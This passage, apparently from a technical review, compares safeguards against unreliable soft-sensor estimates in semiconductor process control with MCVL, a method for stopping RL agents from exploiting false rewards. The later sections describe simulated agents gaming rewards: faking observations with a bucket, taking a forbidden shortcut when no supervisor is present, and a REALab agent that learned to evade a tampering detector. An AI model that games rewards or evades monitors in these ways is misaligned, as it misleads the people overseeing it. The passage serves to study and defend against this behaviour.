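To calculate the index, the software makes two predictions from the same process data, for example with a neural network and a linear regression. It draws a bell curve around each and measures how much the curves overlap. If the predictions are *d* standard deviations apart, the overlap is

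RI = 2Φ(−d/2)

In the patent's simulations, the controller ignores an estimate if the index is below 0.7, which means the predictions differ by more than 0.77 standard deviations. It also ignores an estimate if the process readings are too different from the historical data.

Cheng and colleagues simulated five rounds of 600 wafers each. They measured performance with the process capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average thickness to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A higher value means fewer wafers should fall outside the specification.

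| What the controller used | Average Cpk |
|---|---|
| Actual measurements of every wafer | 1.80 |
| Estimates at full gain | 1.65 |
| Estimates, with gain multiplied by RI | 1.72 |
| Estimates, with gain multiplied by 1 − RI | 1.80 |
| Estimates, with RI for the first 25 wafers and 1 − RI afterwards | 1.78 |

Multiplying by 1 − RI gives the least weight to the estimates with the highest reliance index. If the index falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the gain rises from 0.035 to 0.0875, so the controller responds more strongly to a more doubtful estimate. The rule still worked best on average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a low gain and not from knowing which estimates to trust. Cheng and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a stable process needs only small corrections, but they did not test a fixed low gain, which might have done as well.

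A controller with a low gain corrects real changes slowly. In one round, multiplying the gain by 1 − RI gave an average thickness error of 2.52% over the first 25 wafers, compared with 1.35% at full gain. The patent's switching rule uses a higher gain for these wafers because the process is less stable just after maintenance.

The simulations give better evidence for ignoring isolated bad estimates. Cheng and colleagues added extra disturbances at six wafers in each round. At wafer 50 of the first round, the full-gain controller used a bad estimate and mispolished the next wafer. The restricted controllers ignored the estimate, and their next wafer was barely affected. A related article, *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (Kao, Cheng and colleagues, 2013), warns that using an unreliable estimate can be worse than having none.

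### Does stated confidence reveal drift?

A Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar past cases, gives a variance with each estimate, so it does not need a second model to judge reliability. In *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Wan and McLoone (2017) used this variance to adjust the controller's gain in a polishing case study and reported better control than with methods that ignored reliability.

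The variance is useful for spotting unfamiliar conditions, but it can miss drift. For a new wafer with process readings *x*, it is

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(C + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x, x) is the variance before the model is given any data, the vector *k* holds the similarity of the new wafer to each past wafer, *C* holds the similarities among past wafers, σ² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. Past results affect the formula only through the settings that engineers fit beforehand. If a worn polishing pad removes less material while the readings stay the same, the estimate becomes wrong but its calculated variance does not change.

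The reliance index can miss a drifting input too. Suppose a pressure reading drifts by 2 standard deviations, and the two models multiply it by 0.50 and 0.45. Their estimates move by 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations, so they still differ by only 0.1 and the index is 0.96. The separate check for unusual readings would probably also miss the drift. With the six inputs and the threshold in Cheng and colleagues' simulations, a reading unrelated to the other inputs would have to be more than 7 standard deviations from its average to trigger the check by itself.

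A lower gain delays the harm from a biased estimate. With a gain of 0.35, the controller passes 73% of a sudden bias into the process within three wafers. With a gain of 0.035, it passes on 10% within three wafers and 57% within 24. With any gain above zero, the controller eventually passes on the full bias, as integral action does, unless an actual measurement corrects the process first.

*Gaussian process regression for virtual metrology of microchip quality* (2018) combines a soft sensor with a method for choosing which wafers to measure, and reports estimates about 10% more accurate on average than a standard regression method's. If a plant measured only the wafers with the highest predicted variance, it would favor unfamiliar ones and could miss drift under familiar conditions. Measuring some wafers at random would guard against this.

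### Screening an agent's experience

A learning agent can make a sensor error worse by practising the actions that produce it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* presents a method (MCVL) that tries to prevent this. It applies to agents that learn from stored experiences, each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation.

MCVL first trains the agent on data in which nobody has exploited the reward. This gives it a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come. If a later reward differs enough from the prediction, the software makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps, which was 5,000 in most of the simpler tests. It then runs both copies in a simulation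 and scores them by

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

where Rₜ is the predicted reward at step *t*, *Q* is the value function's prediction at the end of the run, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. The reward model and value function stay fixed during the comparison. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards the experience and restarts the episode.

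Suppose an agent that has learned to push a box upwards finds a button that gives a false reward of 5. A copy of the agent trained on this experience neglects the box to press the button. The reward model has not yet learned about the false reward, so this copy gets a lower score and the agent never trains on the experience. The copy has to be trained far ahead of the agent. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model and value function already favoured the exploit.

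### Seven simulated tasks

The researchers tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a planted way to earn false reward.

| Task | Source of false reward |
|---|---|
| Move a box upwards | A button gives 5 points but can distract the agent from the box |
| Reach a goal | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is absent |
| Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
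| Collect diamonds instead of rocks | A switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable |
| Move a robot arm to a target | Staying in one small area earns 50 points |
| Walk on four legs | Hard footfalls at speed set off a motion-sensor fault |
| Run on two legs | A low front end at speed sets off a fault in a speed sensor |

In every task, MCVL ended up performing about as well on the true reward as an agent trained on that reward. Each comparison used ten training runs. The same learning algorithms without MCVL exploited the false rewards. MCVL also accepted surprising rewards that did no harm. In a version of the box task where collecting the 5 points did not interfere with moving the box, it rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

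The sensor faults on the walking robots model real problems, such as an accelerometer that saturates under heavy impact, but they are much easier to notice than drift. On the four-legged robot, the fault adds ten times the contact force to the reward whenever that force exceeds 400, so the false bonus is more than 4,000 in a single step. By comparison, ordinary reward comes mainly from forward speed, which can be just above 3.5 when the fault occurs. MCVL checks an experience on this robot only if the reward differs from the prediction by at least 2. If a sensor inflated the reward gradually, the difference might never reach 2, because the reward model would keep learning from the slightly inflated rewards already accepted.

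The tomato task is the one most similar to covering a camera lens, because the bucket falsifies what the agent observes. MCVL prevented this exploit only when the researchers scored the two copies in a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' true condition. The simulation served as an independent reference, which a robot with one covered camera would not have.

### The 2ε guarantee and the need for clean data

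MCVL comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *J* be an agent's true performance and *Ĵ* its estimated score, and suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. If MCVL accepts an experience, then

J(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − ε ≥ Ĵ(without) − ε ≥ J(without) − 2ε

Accepting an experience therefore lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with training without it. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects an experience that would raise true performance by more than 2ε.

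The value of this guarantee depends on the size of ε. If the simulation is exact, the error in the score is at most

[(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the reward model and value function. The grid-world tests generally used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. If the true reward is at most 1 per step, ε_R is 0.1 and ε_Q is 2, then ε is 2.0. One accepted experience could therefore reduce performance by 4.0 out of a possible 20. The researchers expect smaller losses in practice because both copies' scores contain similar errors. But the guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so it does not limit the total loss from accepting many.

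To use the guarantee, engineers would have to know ε, which requires knowing the true reward. A sensor that was already wrong when they collected the initial data could make ε large without any sign of trouble. In the box task, MCVL with no initial training did no better than an unprotected agent, but 300 training steps on clean data let all ten runs avoid the exploit. The researchers collected clean data for the grid worlds in versions with the exploit removed, and for the robots they used random movements, which rarely set off the faults. A plant would need records from before its instruments went wrong. Byron might not have had them, since its ultrasonic meters already indicated a correction of about 2% in the first tests.

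MCVL can also become less reliable when later conditions differ from the initial ones. In the shortcut task, this happened when the number of supervisors shown increased from one to ten, even though the change was purely visual. The method also cannot correct a badly designed reward that was present in the initial data, because the reward model will have learned that reward.

### Performance lost and harm avoided

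Checking each suspicious experience slows training. The simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train with MCVL, and the two-legged robot took about four and a half hours instead of one. MCVL's average true performance on the two-legged robot was slightly lower than that of the agent trained on the true reward, possibly because MCVL rejected some useful experiences, but the difference was within the margin of error.

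A simpler restriction, freezing the reward model after its initial training, was often enough. The agent kept learning from the frozen model's predicted rewards, and this matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in the shortcut task, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run on the four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, so its predicted reward rose far beyond what was achievable while its true performance collapsed. Freezing the model stops it from learning false rewards, but an optimizer can still exploit the errors already in it.

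Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy can prevent improvement as well as exploitation. The researchers calculated whether a penalty for leaving the trusted policy could, at any strength, rank a well-trained agent above both that policy and an exploiting agent. No strength worked in any of the ten runs of the diamond task. In the shortcut task, some strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the method.

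Byron allows a rough estimate of how limiting corrections would have affected a working plant. Given their stated uncertainties, its two kinds of flow meter could differ by about 1.27%. If the station had refused to apply any larger correction until someone explained the difference, Unit 1's average correction would have been 1.27% instead of 2.4%, and its excess power about 1.3% instead of 2.5%. The same limit would have allowed the full correction at Ringhals, where deposits made the meters read about 1% high. A plant with heavier deposits would have lost output until it found another way to justify the correction. At Byron, the limit would have prevented only about half the excess, whereas the tracer test identified the faulty meter. But the limit could have taken effect in May 2000, almost four years before the test.

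### Restrictions combined with monitoring

MCVL includes a simple monitor, since it runs its check when a reward is surprising. In the box task, an agent that instead discarded every surprising reward automatically also lost useful experiences and never reached the best performance. Checking only the surprising rewards worked about as well as checking every experience and used less computation.

The software's response to an alarm also matters. When the researchers kept rejected experiences but replaced their rewards with a large penalty, the protection became less reliable. The penalties also discouraged the temporary copies from exploiting the reward, so the comparison was less likely to reveal the next harmful experience. In REALab, by contrast, the agent trained against the tampering detector's penalties and learned to evade the detector.

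Zhai and Shardt combined monitoring with a change to the controller and tested this in simulated water tanks. An index triggered a correction when the mismatch between the soft sensor and the process became unacceptable. The software then identified the mismatch from recent data and added a compensating signal to the control action, leaving the soft sensor unchanged. The index returned to normal about 800 seconds after the alarm. This method avoids retraining a soft sensor on bad data, but the test used a simple linear model.

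The semiconductor simulations also combined monitoring with restriction, because the controller ignored estimates that failed either check. They did not include an alarm for slow drift, such as a CUSUM of the differences between measured and estimated values. A plant could use such an alarm to set the gain on estimates to zero until engineers had recalibrated the soft sensor. The controller would then rely on the few measured wafers, so it would correct real changes, such as polishing pad wear, more slowly.

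Neither Schweidtmann and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a validity boundary with a drift alarm, and MCVL has no results from a physical robot. Luo and colleagues' re-rendered rewards also restrict what a policy can learn from. They reduced failures on a physical arm, although all the training took place in simulation.
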